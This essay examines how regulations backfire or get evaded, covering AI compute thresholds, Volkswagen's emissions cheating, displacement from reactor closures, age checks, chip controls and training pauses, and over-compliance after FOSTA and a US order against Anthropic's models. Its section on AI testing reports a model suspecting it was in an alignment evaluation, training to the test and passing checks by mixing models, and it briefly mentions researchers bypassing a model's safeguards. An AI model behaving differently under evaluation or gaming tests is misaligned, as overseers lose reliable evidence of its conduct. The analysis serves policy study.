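2. Fit a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bins at the threshold. Otherwise the pile would pull the curve up towards itself.
3. Read off the height of the curve in the bins that were left out. That height is the expected number, or counterfactual.
4. Subtract it from the number found: excess = number found − number expected.
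5. Correct for where the extra cases came from. A car that moved up to 1,520 kilograms is missing from a lower bin, so the first curve is slightly too low. Ito and Sallee put the missing cars back, fitted the curve again and repeated this until the answer stopped changing.

The same method could apply to AI models if enough people knew how much computation went into them. The next table uses invented counts and an imaginary law that applies above 10 × 10^24 operations. Each bin's upper end is about 1.6 times its lower end.

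| Computation used in training (× 10^24 operations) | Models found (invented) | Models expected from the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 to 4 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 to 6.3 | 10 | 10 |
| 6.3 to 10, just below the line | 13 | 8 |
| 10 to 16, just above the line | 5 | 6 |
| 16 to 25 | 4 | 4 |
| 25 to 40 | 2 | 2 |

There are 13 models just below the line, 5 more than the expected 8. Chance could explain this excess, so it does not show that five developers held back to avoid the law. If 8 is the right average and models appear independently of each other, 13 or more would appear about 6 percent of the time. In practice this would happen more often, because the 8 is itself an estimate. The count would have to reach 16, twice the expected number, to bring the probability below 1 percent.

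With ten times as many models, the same pattern would be overwhelming evidence, because 130 models where one expects 80 would occur by chance less than once in a million times. The bin just above the line can also provide evidence. Here it holds 5 models where the curve predicts 6, which is almost no evidence either way. If it held only 1, a count that low would occur by chance about 2 percent of the time, and the two bins together would be much stronger evidence than the excess below the line alone.

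### The lines in the AI laws

The main threshold in the EU's AI Act is 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations a computer performs. If training a general-purpose model takes more than that, the Act presumes the model poses "systemic risk" and gives its developer extra duties. The threshold in the American state laws is ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP.

The European threshold is less rigid than the French and Japanese ones. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) explains that the European Commission can decide that a model below 10^25 FLOP has the same high-impact capabilities as those above it, and can change the number as technology develops. A developer that stops at 9 × 10^24 therefore can't be certain of escaping the extra duties, which weakens the reason to stop there. A lower European threshold applies to companies that modify someone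 else's systemic-risk model. They take on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of 10^25 FLOP, according to Out-Law News, the law firm Pinsent Masons' news service. In 2025 the EU's AI Office assumed that no existing modification was that large, so there were no modifications to bunch at this threshold.

Frontier companies are unlikely to limit their computation to stay below either threshold. A developer that plans to use 5 × 10^26 FLOP would have to cut that by 98 percent to fall below the European threshold. Any bunching should appear among smaller developers whose models would otherwise slightly exceed a threshold. Even they may prefer to comply if the duties cost little compared with training, as the invented example above suggests.

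### What the data can show so far

Nobody seems to have published a search for bunching at either threshold. The most useful data come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models and estimates how much computation went into them. It lists 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, up to about the middle of 2025. It identified another 22 that it believes are below that threshold but can't confidently rule out. Accurate estimates matter most for some of these 22, because a model that a developer had kept just below the threshold would probably be among them.

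Epoch AI gives a numerical estimate of training compute for 25 of the 33 models. Six estimates lie between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the European threshold, where bunching below the threshold would leave a gap. This is weak evidence against bunching, because the EU's duties for such models began only in August 2025 and developers had little reason to avoid them earlier. Only two estimates exceed 10^26 FLOP, those for xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and Epoch AI labels the Claude estimate speculative. The list is more useful as a baseline for later comparisons than as a test of either law.

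The estimates are also rough. When a developer publishes a model's number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it) and the number of tokens (fragments of text) it learned from, the computation is estimated as six times the product of the two. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Without such details, Epoch AI often infers the computation from how well the model does on standard tests. When it tried this on models whose computation it knew, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size would move a typical model in the invented table above into a different bin.

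In the French study, Garicano and colleagues simulated how the bulge they found in firm sizes would look if the sizes were recorded less accurately. When sizes were typically off by a factor of about 1.65, the bulge was almost impossible to see. AI models that had bunched as strongly as the French firms could therefore go unnoticed in data with errors of a factor of 2.2.

Whether a model falls above or below the threshold can also depend on the judgement of whoever compiles the data. Inflection reported using 40 percent of GPT-4's computation for its Inflection-2.5 model, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4, just below the threshold. Epoch AI nevertheless listed it at 10^25 because it outperformed an earlier Inflection model with that figure. This decision is reasonable, but a few more like it could create or remove a cluster of five models.

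Developers could solve much of this by publishing their models' training computation, but fewer of them do. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that American developers have not directly reported it in recent years, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose several of the details others could use to calculate it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose, and training computation was among the subjects they disclosed least about. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the questions and the set of companies had also changed. A clearer case is AI21 Labs, which disclosed a figure of 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 and none in 2025.

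That figure is far below both thresholds, so AI21 Labs was presumably not hiding a model that had crossed one. Companies have other reasons for secrecy, such as keeping rivals from learning how they train their models. Whatever the reason, outsiders lose the data they need to detect bunching just as the laws that might cause it take effect.

Regulators are in a better position because they can ask developers, though they would still have to check the answers, as the French case shows. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, produced for the European Commission, describes how to estimate training computation from the hardware or from the number of parameters. It also discusses how to verify declared training runs and find undeclared ones. A regulator that made both estimates for each model near the threshold could catch some false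 declarations, much as Askenazy and colleagues did by comparing tax returns with payrolls.

Having too few models to study should become less of a problem. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. But a bunching study needs many models close to the threshold, and most of the additional ones may be well above it.

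### A technical reason to train with less

If models cluster just below 10^25 FLOP, developers might have held back because of the law, or they might have found a better use for the computation. For several years they have been moving some of it away from initial training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Some now goes to further training, such as rewarding the model for correct solutions, and some to inference, the calculation a model performs each time it answers a question. A model that can reason at length before it answers often does better than a larger one that can't.

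*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, well below both thresholds. With 10,000 times more computation for each answer, it might perform as well as a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, which is above both. Developers can also make the final training run smaller by first running experiments to find a more efficient method. According to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, the final run accounts for less than half of what developers spend on computation for research.

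Further training and inference have different legal consequences. The EU's threshold applies to the cumulative computation used in training, and California's law explicitly includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer therefore can't stay below either threshold by moving work from initial training to further training. But an outsider who estimates computation by multiplying a model's parameters by the amount of initial training text will miss the further training. The outsider may then record models just below a threshold they have legally crossed, and mistake the resulting cluster for a sign that developers are avoiding the rules.

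Inference doesn't count towards either threshold. A developer might rely on it to avoid the law, or might have ignored the law and wanted the best model for its money. Either way, a very capable model escapes duties meant for such models. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models whose later training lets them benefit from heavy use of inference. This would cover more of the models that matter but make the rule more complicated.

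The best way to tell avoidance from technical change is by where models pile up. A general move towards inference should reduce training computation across a wide range, without a pile near 10^25 or 10^26. Avoidance should produce a pile right below one of these numbers and a gap right above it. But both numbers are round, and people round their estimates, which could also create a pile. Inflection reported a figure of 10^25 for its Inflection-2 model in November 2023, before the EU had adopted its Act. The Japanese steps, at weights such as 1,270 and 1,520 kilograms, did not have this problem.

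Moving the threshold would provide a much stronger test, as it did in Japan. If the Commission used its power to raise the threshold to, say, 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and a cluster of models then disappeared at the old threshold and formed at the new one, technical change would be a poor explanation. Researchers would need good records from before the change of models on both sides of the old threshold.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

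A company can also keep a product that is subject to the regulation but design it to pass the compliance test without meeting the standard in normal use. Volkswagen did this with its diesel cars, and researchers discovered the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions on the road instead of in the laboratory.

American regulators tested new cars in a laboratory, on rollers, with a fixed pattern of speeds. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emitted on the road. The group expected low emissions and hoped to use the results to argue for cleaner diesels in Europe. The engineers fitted a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5 with portable measuring equipment and drove them on five kinds of route in California. They also drove the Passat from Los Angeles to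 Seattle and back, nearly 4,000 kilometres.

The US limit for nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form smog, was 0.043 grams per kilometre. On the road, the Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times that amount and the Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both cars had met the limit in the California regulator's laboratory. Road driving is often harder on an engine than a laboratory test, which might have explained a modest difference. But the BMW stayed at or below the limit on most routes, so a diesel car could be about as clean on the road as in the laboratory.

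The university published its results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars that December to update their software, but the California regulator retested them and still found high emissions. In September 2015, while regulators were refusing to approve its next diesel models, the company admitted that its cars had software designed to detect emissions tests. The US Environmental Protection Agency explained that the software detected tests from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and turned on the full emission controls only during a test. At other times the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. The software was in about 482,000 cars in the United States and, according to Volkswagen, about 11 million worldwide.

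More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have revealed this, however carefully regulators ran them. A good test result is evidence about ordinary use only if the product behaves the same way in both, and someone has to check that by measuring outside the test. The check can be small. Three cars were enough here because the discrepancy was very large and one of the cars showed that it was avoidable.

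### Tests of AI models

AI models may behave differently in a test even if nobody designed them to cheat. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. If this suspicion makes a model more careful, good results are weaker evidence of how it will act elsewhere.

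Developers can also improve a test score without making the model safer, by training it on material that resembles the test. To judge how far this has happened, outsiders need to know how much the training data overlap with the test questions, but Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies they scored disclosed this adequately. Companies published many test results, but often with too little detail for others to reproduce them.

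Even when a test is run honestly, a provider may be able to pass it without improving its models. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) studied a regulator that can see only a model's outputs and wants every provider that meets a requirement to enter the market and every other provider to stay out. They proved that the regulator can achieve this only if providers can't pass by mixing services that would each fail. Suppose that a medical model must be correct at least 65 percent of the time for men and at least 65 percent for women. One model scores 90 percent for men and 50 for women, and another scores the reverse, so both fail. A provider that picks one of them at random for each question scores 70 percent for both groups and passes.

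Patients of both sexes now get equally good answers on average, which may be all the regulator wanted. If it wanted a model that is reliable for everyone, it chose the wrong requirement. Singh and colleagues point out that a checklist can have this weakness even if each item would be sound on its own. Their proof covers only providers whose test results come from the same service that customers use, not those that, like Volkswagen, supply one thing to the tester and another to the public.

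For AI, the nearest equivalent of driving the car on the road is comparing test results with the model's behaviour in ordinary use, which requires access to records that developers hold. An easier check is to write new questions after the developer has finished the model and compare its scores on them and on the published test. If the new questions are equally hard and the score falls sharply, the developer has probably trained the model for the test. But if the model can recognise both sets of questions as tests, it may do equally well on both and still behave differently with customers.

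## Activity that moves outside the rule

Companies and their customers can respond to a rule by moving an activity to a place, product or supplier that the rule does not cover. This is called displacement, and it can leave people worse off if the activity is more dangerous after the move.

Suppose that a rule ends a dangerous activity wherever it applies. Let L be the share of the activity that moves elsewhere, and let h be how dangerous the moved activity becomes, as a multiple of how dangerous it was before. If the original harm counts as 1, the harm afterwards is L × h, so:

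net effect = 1 − L × h

The rule backfires when L × h is greater than 1. Suppose a product injures 100 people a year until a government bans it. Sixty percent of buyers give it up, and 40 percent switch to a substitute that is three times as risky. Those who switch would have suffered 40 injuries a year with the old product, but they suffer 120 with the substitute. L × h is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so the ban has raised injuries by a fifth even though most buyers stopped. If only 30 percent had switched, the ban would have reduced injuries to 90.

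If a substitute is no more dangerous than the original activity, the rule can backfire only if the substitute attracts more activity than the rule ended. If the substitute is ten times as dangerous, it needs to attract just over a tenth as much activity as the rule ended. The amount of activity the substitute attracts relative to what the rule ended (L) is usually easier to measure than its relative danger (h), because researchers can find out within weeks where customers went, while the harm may take years to appear.

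The formula also assumes that giving up the activity harms nobody. That is reasonable for a dangerous toy, but not for electricity.

### Closing reactors after Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami caused an accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station. All of the country's nuclear power stations eventually stopped operating. Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors within months and two more by 2017. Both countries wanted to avoid another accident, but they still needed electricity.

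Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated what replaced the German reactors. The closures make a good test because they followed a sudden political decision, and the economics of nuclear power had not changed. Even so, a simple comparison of 2010 with 2017 would mislead, because Germany more than doubled its renewable capacity in those years and coal became cheaper. They therefore estimated the counterfactual as follows:

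1. They collected hourly data on electricity production, demand, weather and fuel prices.
2. They trained a machine-learning model to predict how much each power plant would produce under given conditions.
3. They ran the model once with the reactors closed and once with the reactors still operating.
4. They converted the difference in each plant's output into costs, including deaths from local air pollution.

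Winters, in *The Unintended Consequences*, a graphic for the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, sets the two scenarios side by side. The figures are in terawatt-hours a year, and negative imports mean that Germany sold more electricity abroad than it bought:

| Source of electricity | With the phase-out | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 86.2 | 139.4 | −53.2 |
| Coal, including lignite | 278.7 | 244.1 | +34.6 |
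| Gas and oil | 50.9 | 42.3 | +8.6 |
| Net imports | −17.2 | −27.4 | +10.2 |
| Renewables and others | 175.8 | 175.8 | 0 |

Other sources replaced all of the lost nuclear output, so L was about 1. Coal alone replaced about two-thirds. Deaths from air pollution were 8,550 a year with the phase-out and 7,407 without it, a difference of about 1,100. In their working paper, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha put the total cost at $12 billion a year, more than 70 percent of it from these deaths. In the later journal version, they lowered the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year but still attributed most of the cost to air pollution.

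The last row of the table overstates the deaths caused by the phase-out if losing nuclear power led Germany to build wind and solar plants faster, because a Germany that had kept its reactors would then have had fewer of those plants and burned more coal. *Out of phase* (Deschenes 2022) reports that coal and imports still replaced most of the nuclear output until 2019, even after accounting for faster investment in renewables.

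Other estimates vary widely with the counterfactual they use. WePlanet, a campaign group, estimated 19,200 premature deaths by assuming that coal replaced 98 percent of the lost nuclear power. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* (2025) puts avoidable deaths at 5,800. For comparison, 1,100 deaths a year would total 11,000 over a decade.

Whether the phase-out backfired also depends on how many deaths it prevented. Deschenes acknowledges that its benefits, a lower risk of accidents and less nuclear waste, are hard to quantify. But for the phase-out to break even on deaths alone, the closed reactors would have had to kill an average of 1,100 people a year had they stayed open, for instance through an accident every ten years that killed 11,000. Western reactors have never caused close to that many deaths. The phase-out therefore probably caused more deaths than it prevented,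 even if the true figure is half of 1,100.

Mark Delucchi, an energy researcher quoted in Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power*, thinks the more important question is how much nuclear power the world should have in the long run, after it gives up fossil fuels. He may well be right, but a country that rejects nuclear power in the long run can still close its coal plants first.

Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, attribute the additional deaths in Japan to higher electricity prices instead. Electricity became more expensive when fossil fuels replaced nuclear power, so people used less energy, and more of them died in very cold weather. The researchers compared regions where prices rose by different amounts and estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities, which contain 28 percent of the population.

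These people died because they used less electricity, not because the substitute was dangerous. The formula above misses such deaths, so for essential goods it needs another term for the harm of doing without. The estimate leaves out any deaths from the additional air pollution. The harm from using less electricity was probably smaller in Germany, where wholesale prices rose by only about 4 percent according to the model.

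Neidell and colleagues concluded that the shutdown had contributed to more deaths than the accident, though the abstract of a later version of the study omits this claim. The shutdown could not undo the accident, so the right comparison for judging the policy is with the deaths that future accidents would have caused if the reactors had kept running, and nobody knows how many there would have been. The government could have closed the reactors and helped people pay for heating, which might have prevented many of the deaths from the shutdown at a modest cost.

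### Age checks on pornography websites

People can leave a regulated online supplier in seconds. Louisiana began requiring pornography websites to verify visitors' ages in January 2023, and another 24 US states have followed. Pornhub, the largest such site, introduced checks in Louisiana but blocked all visitors from most of the other states. XVideos, a Czech competitor, ignored the laws. Visitors could switch to XVideos or use a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location by routing the connection through a server elsewhere. People in Italy also used VPNs when their country temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023.

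Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, followed these reactions in Google's figures on what people search for. Their method, synthetic control, is easiest to see for one state. They combined other states, each with its own weight, into an artificial Louisiana whose searches had followed the same path as the real one's before the law. Any difference that opened up afterwards is the estimated effect. For all the states together they used a more general version of the same idea. In the first three months the results were:

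| What people searched for | Change compared with the estimate of no law |
|---|---|
| Pornhub | −51% |
| XVideos | +48.1% |
| VPN | +23.6% |
| "Porn" | +4.3% |

The researchers registered their predictions in advance, so they could not choose the analysis that gave the most appealing result. They also made 800 estimates for each search term, using different dates, methods and groups of states. The direction of the result was the same in at least 98 percent of the estimates for each of the two named websites, and in 81 percent for VPNs. Texas provides a further check because a court delayed its law, and searches for Pornhub did not drop until the law took effect. The journal version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), reports the same percentages for both websites and for VPNs.

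After the law, searches for Pornhub fell 51 percent and searches for XVideos rose 48 percent. Before it, there were about 300 searches for Pornhub for every 100 for XVideos. On that scale, Pornhub lost 153 searches and XVideos gained 48, so a little under a third of the lost searches moved. Someone who looked only at Pornhub would have overestimated the effect of the law by about half.

Google search data overstate the laws' effect because Google assigns each search to the user's apparent location. A person in Texas whose VPN shows an Oregon location disappears from the Texan figures. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) avoided this problem by using browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 people who had agreed to install tracking software, which recorded visits whether or not the person used a VPN.

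Of every 100 hours the panel had spent on the top 25 pornography websites, about 50 were on sites that never restricted access. Of the other 50 hours, 30 continued through VPNs, 10 moved to sites without age checks, and 10 stopped. L is therefore 40 out of 50, or 0.8, far higher than the search figures suggest.

With an L of 0.8, the laws would backfire if the average displaced hour were more than 1.25 times as harmful as before. But 30 of the 40 displaced hours were on the same websites as before, where an hour should be about as harmful as it was, unless the VPN adds a danger of its own. The other 10 hours would then have to be more than twice as harmful on average for the laws to backfire, since 30 + (10 × 2) = 50, which is the break-even total (40 × 1.25). Sites that ignore age checks might also be careless about illegal material, but Brown and colleagues measured time, not harm.

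The panel also included only adults, although the laws are meant to protect minors, and Lang and colleagues couldn't separate users by age. Brown and colleagues think that the reactions of 18- to 24-year-olds offer a clue to how teenagers behave. That is plausible, but it is a poor substitute for data on minors. Both studies still establish that the laws reduced use by much less than the regulated website's own figures suggest.

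### Chip export controls and distillation

Paz argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) that AI rules based on risk categories tend to displace harm rather than remove it, for example from visible companies to obscure ones. The argument is conceptual and includes no estimate of how much activity moves or how dangerous it becomes. Evidence from the age-verification laws suggests that a rule can lose most of its effect to displacement and still do some good.

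The best-documented case in AI concerns export controls. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in order to limit the computation available to Chinese developers. Developers that can't buy enough chips can turn to distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This requires less computation because the stronger model's developer has already done much of the work. They can also use chips made in China.

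On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026). Two months later, Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) drew on more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. It found that Chinese organisations were using increasingly sophisticated ways to learn from American models, and that China hoped in part to offset tighter controls on chips.

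An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told the agency that it was one factor among several. In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

This disagreement is about why the gap narrowed. The US official could be right about that even if the controls didn't cause the distillation. Distillation saves money even for a company with all the chips it wants. Companies without a chip shortage also build on foreign models. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now base products on Chinese models that anyone can download.

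The documents that Reuters reviewed are better evidence of a link than timing alone, because they bear on what Chinese organisations were trying to do. A stronger test would compare Chinese developers that had stockpiled chips, or could rent them abroad, with developers that had little access to them. If the controls drive distillation, developers with less access should rely on it more, and the difference should grow each time the United States tightens the rules.

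Reuters notes that distillation could undercut the chip controls. It is harder to see how it could make them backfire, because without the controls Chinese developers could have had the chips and distilled American models as well. Distillation therefore makes up for only part of what the controls took away, unless the chip shortage leads developers to improve it a great deal. The controls' net effect on safety could be worse than their effect on capabilities, since a developer that copies a model's abilities may not copy its safeguards. Nobody seems to have measured how often that happens.

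Growth in China's own chip industry is a more likely way for the controls to backfire, though a slow one. The controls give Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from American companies such as Nvidia, and the added revenue helps them improve faster. But China was subsidising its chip industry long before 2022, so only the additional progress counts as an effect of the controls. The controls would backfire if Chinese factories eventually supplied more computation than China would have had with unrestricted imports. Until then, they leave China with less. Even if the two amounts were equal, the United States would lose the ability to threaten to cut off China's supply.

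### Would a pause store up hardware?

A rule can also move an activity to a later date. Some people have proposed a pause in training the most powerful models, to give safety research time to catch up. Critics object that a pause on training would not stop factories from making chips or researchers from finding more efficient methods. When the pause ended, they argue, developers could use this stored-up capacity, often called a hardware overhang, and AI would improve in one large jump.

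As an invented example, suppose the computation available for the largest training run doubles every six months. Without a pause, developers train models at 2, 4, 8 and 16 times the original scale over two years, with six months to study each before the next. With a two-year pause on all larger runs, they go straight from the original scale to 16 times that scale. The first model after the pause is as large as it would have been without one, but nobody has seen the three smaller models, whose failures might have served as a warning. In the formula, L is close to 1 because nearly all the growth happens later, and h is above 1 if a sudden jump is more dangerous than gradual steps.

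One reply is that hardware would grow more slowly during a pause. Companies buy chips because they expect to sell better models, so a pause that investors believed in would reduce chip orders. If the doubling time lengthened from six months to a year, the jump in computation after a two-year pause would be 4 times instead of 16. Developers would also need to run smaller experiments before they could use that much more computation well.

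Regulators could also prevent the jump by ending the pause in stages, for example by letting the permitted size of training runs double every few months. Developers would then have to train the intermediate models. This answers the objection fairly well in principle, but governments would have to enforce the limit while companies own enough idle hardware to exceed it many times over.

A pause that restricted research as well as training would let fewer improvements in methods build up while it lasted. A limit on training alone would not slow those improvements. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would restrict both dangerous AI research and the scale of training. Because the two countries don't trust each other, much of the proposal concerns how each could verify that the other complies.

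A pause in one country may also shift AI development to other countries, where developers can carry on. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). That plan puts international coordination before serious domestic regulation. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* considers whether it may be better to begin with domestic rules. It defines "pacing the frontier" as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction reach a specified level of capability. That is a more useful target than the length of a pause, because a long pause can delay a dangerous capability by very little.

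Delaying a model's training may delay dangerous capabilities by much less time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continued. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay was voluntary, so it is not an effect of any AI law.

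Two to three days is 5 to 7 percent of six weeks. If the estimate is right, the pause barely postpones dangerous capabilities, roughly as critics of pauses would predict. But it is a model's forecast about one company that stopped one kind of work for a short time, and a pause that bound every developer and covered research could postpone them much longer. The estimate also doesn't suggest a backfire, since the capabilities still arrive slightly later. The six weeks might be worthwhile even without any postponement, if Anthropic uses them to make the model safer or harder to steal.

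## Companies that do more than the rule asks

Pornhub blocked all visitors from most of the states with age-verification laws, including adults whom those laws allowed in. This is an example of over-compliance, in which a firm blocks, marks or withdraws more than a rule requires. Over-compliance mainly harms people the rule was not meant to affect.

Over-compliance is often a sensible decision for the firm. Suppose that a website earns $20 from each advertisement and would pay a $10,000 penalty for each unlawful one. If p is the chance that a doubtful advertisement is unlawful, the website loses money by publishing it when:

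p × penalty > profit

With these figures, the website blocks any advertisement with more than a 0.2 percent chance of being unlawful. If 1,000 advertisements each have a 0.3 percent chance, on average 3 are unlawful. Publishing them all would earn $20,000 and cost $30,000 in penalties, so the website blocks all 1,000. The advertisers behind the 997 lawful ones may lose far more than $20 each, but the website doesn't count their losses.

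The website could also check each advertisement. Whether it does so depends on the cost of telling lawful from unlawful cases. If a check always gives the right answer, the most profitable choices are:

| Chance that the advertisement is unlawful | If a check costs $15 | If a check costs $25 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.15% | Publish without checking | Publish without checking |
| 0.15% to 0.2% | Check | Publish without checking |
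| 0.2% to 25% | Check | Block |
| Above 25% | Block | Block |

If checking an advertisement costs $15, the website publishes the 997 lawful ones and still makes a small profit. If a check costs $25, which is more than an advertisement earns, the website never checks and publishes none of the 997. A legislature can therefore reduce over-compliance, without reducing the penalty, by writing a rule that makes it cheap for firms to tell what is lawful.

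### The sex-trafficking law of 2018

In April 2018 the United States adopted the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, known as FOSTA. Until then, federal law had protected websites from most liability for what their users posted. FOSTA removed part of that protection in cases involving sex trafficking. It also made it a crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate another person's prostitution, punishable by up to 10 years in prison, or 25 in aggravated cases.

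Craigslist, a classified ads site, closed its American personals section in March 2018, two days after the Senate passed the bill and before the president signed it. Many people who used the section were just looking for a date. Craigslist said it could not take the risk without endangering its other services. The personals were free, so the profit in the formula was about zero, and almost any risk was enough to justify closing them. Reddit closed several forums that week, and Pounced.org, a small dating site for fans of animal characters, shut down. Cloudflare, an American company that protects websites from attacks, stopped serving Switter, an Australian-run social network for sex workers.

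The best-known closure was Backpage, a large site for sex advertisements. Federal agents seized it under older laws five days before the president signed FOSTA, so FOSTA did not cause the closure.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Sex Trafficking: Online Platforms and Federal Prosecutions* (2021) that prosecutors had used the law's new criminal charge in one case by March 2021. Since 2014 they had brought at least 11 cases against people who ran such platforms, and they told the auditors that older charges, such as racketeering and money laundering, had worked well.

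The auditors also found that some platforms had moved their servers abroad after the Backpage seizure and FOSTA. Backpage had generally answered legal requests for information, but foreign sites may ignore them, and getting evidence through another government can take years. According to a 2019 FBI document, the bureau had become significantly less able to find victims and traffickers after Backpage closed.

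One prosecution in three years suggests that Craigslist faced a smaller risk than it feared, at least from federal prosecutors. But Craigslist couldn't have known that in 2018, and an appeals court did not adopt a narrow reading of the law until 2023. The low count does not prove that the law achieved nothing, because an effective deterrent would also leave few people to prosecute. The auditors' findings don't show that FOSTA backfired, either. The clearest damage to investigations came from the Backpage seizure, and nobody knows how much trafficking there would have been without the law.

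### The order to cut off foreign nationals

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one AI model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, especially against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Three days later the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic turned both models off for everyone, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July.

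Anthropic went further than the order required because the order took effect at once and, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A check at login would not have been enough. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, points out that many requests reach a model through other companies' software. When an American firm's sales tool sends a question to Claude, the person who typed it may be a foreign employee in Ohio or a contractor in India.

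The government's main reason was a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials on 11 June that its researchers had got past the safeguards, and that at least five other companies also called the administration. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports another reason, the fear that an organisation in China had already used Mythos. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the evidence for this was unclear, and that Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company.

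The two sides also disagree about what happened before the order. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he refused. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the company's attitude. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything, and that the first call included no details, only a request to take the model down within 90 minutes.

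How much good the order did depends on what the weakness exposed. Officials told Fox Business that it gave access to the more advanced model's full cyberattack abilities. Anthropic says it exposed nothing unique to Mythos, and that less capable models, including competitors', found the same software flaws in the company's tests. If so, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have done the same work with another model, and the order had little direct effect. Anthropic's account is more detailed, but the company had an interest in making the problem look minor.

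### What the defenders lost

In an open letter, nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the order. They argued that it took the best models away from defenders while Chinese models were only months behind, according to Bracy's summary in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. An article from CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, similarly argues that the order handicapped defenders without deterring attackers.

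The letter also says that Anthropic's models are good at finding software flaws but "not uniquely good", and that security teams use several others every day. This weakens the letter's complaint, because if other models were nearly as useful, the order took little from defenders, though it also did little to stop attackers. Both sides lost more if Fable 5 was much better than the rest.

The complaint is stronger for Mythos 5. Only vetted organisations had access to it, and they used it for defence, so unless the suspicion about China was correct, withdrawing it hurt almost only defenders. Some of the harm was probably temporary, since a defender who missed a flaw in June could still find it in July, but an attacker could have found it first. None of the critics estimated how many flaws went unfixed because of the withdrawal.

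### Where the customers went

The order could also have pushed customers to models with weaker safeguards. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, launched its GLM-5.2 model one day after Fable 5 went offline. *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026) quotes an analyst who took the "Zhipu rally" as a sign that the market had seen the opportunity. The rally is evidence of what investors expected customers to do, but customers may have acted differently.

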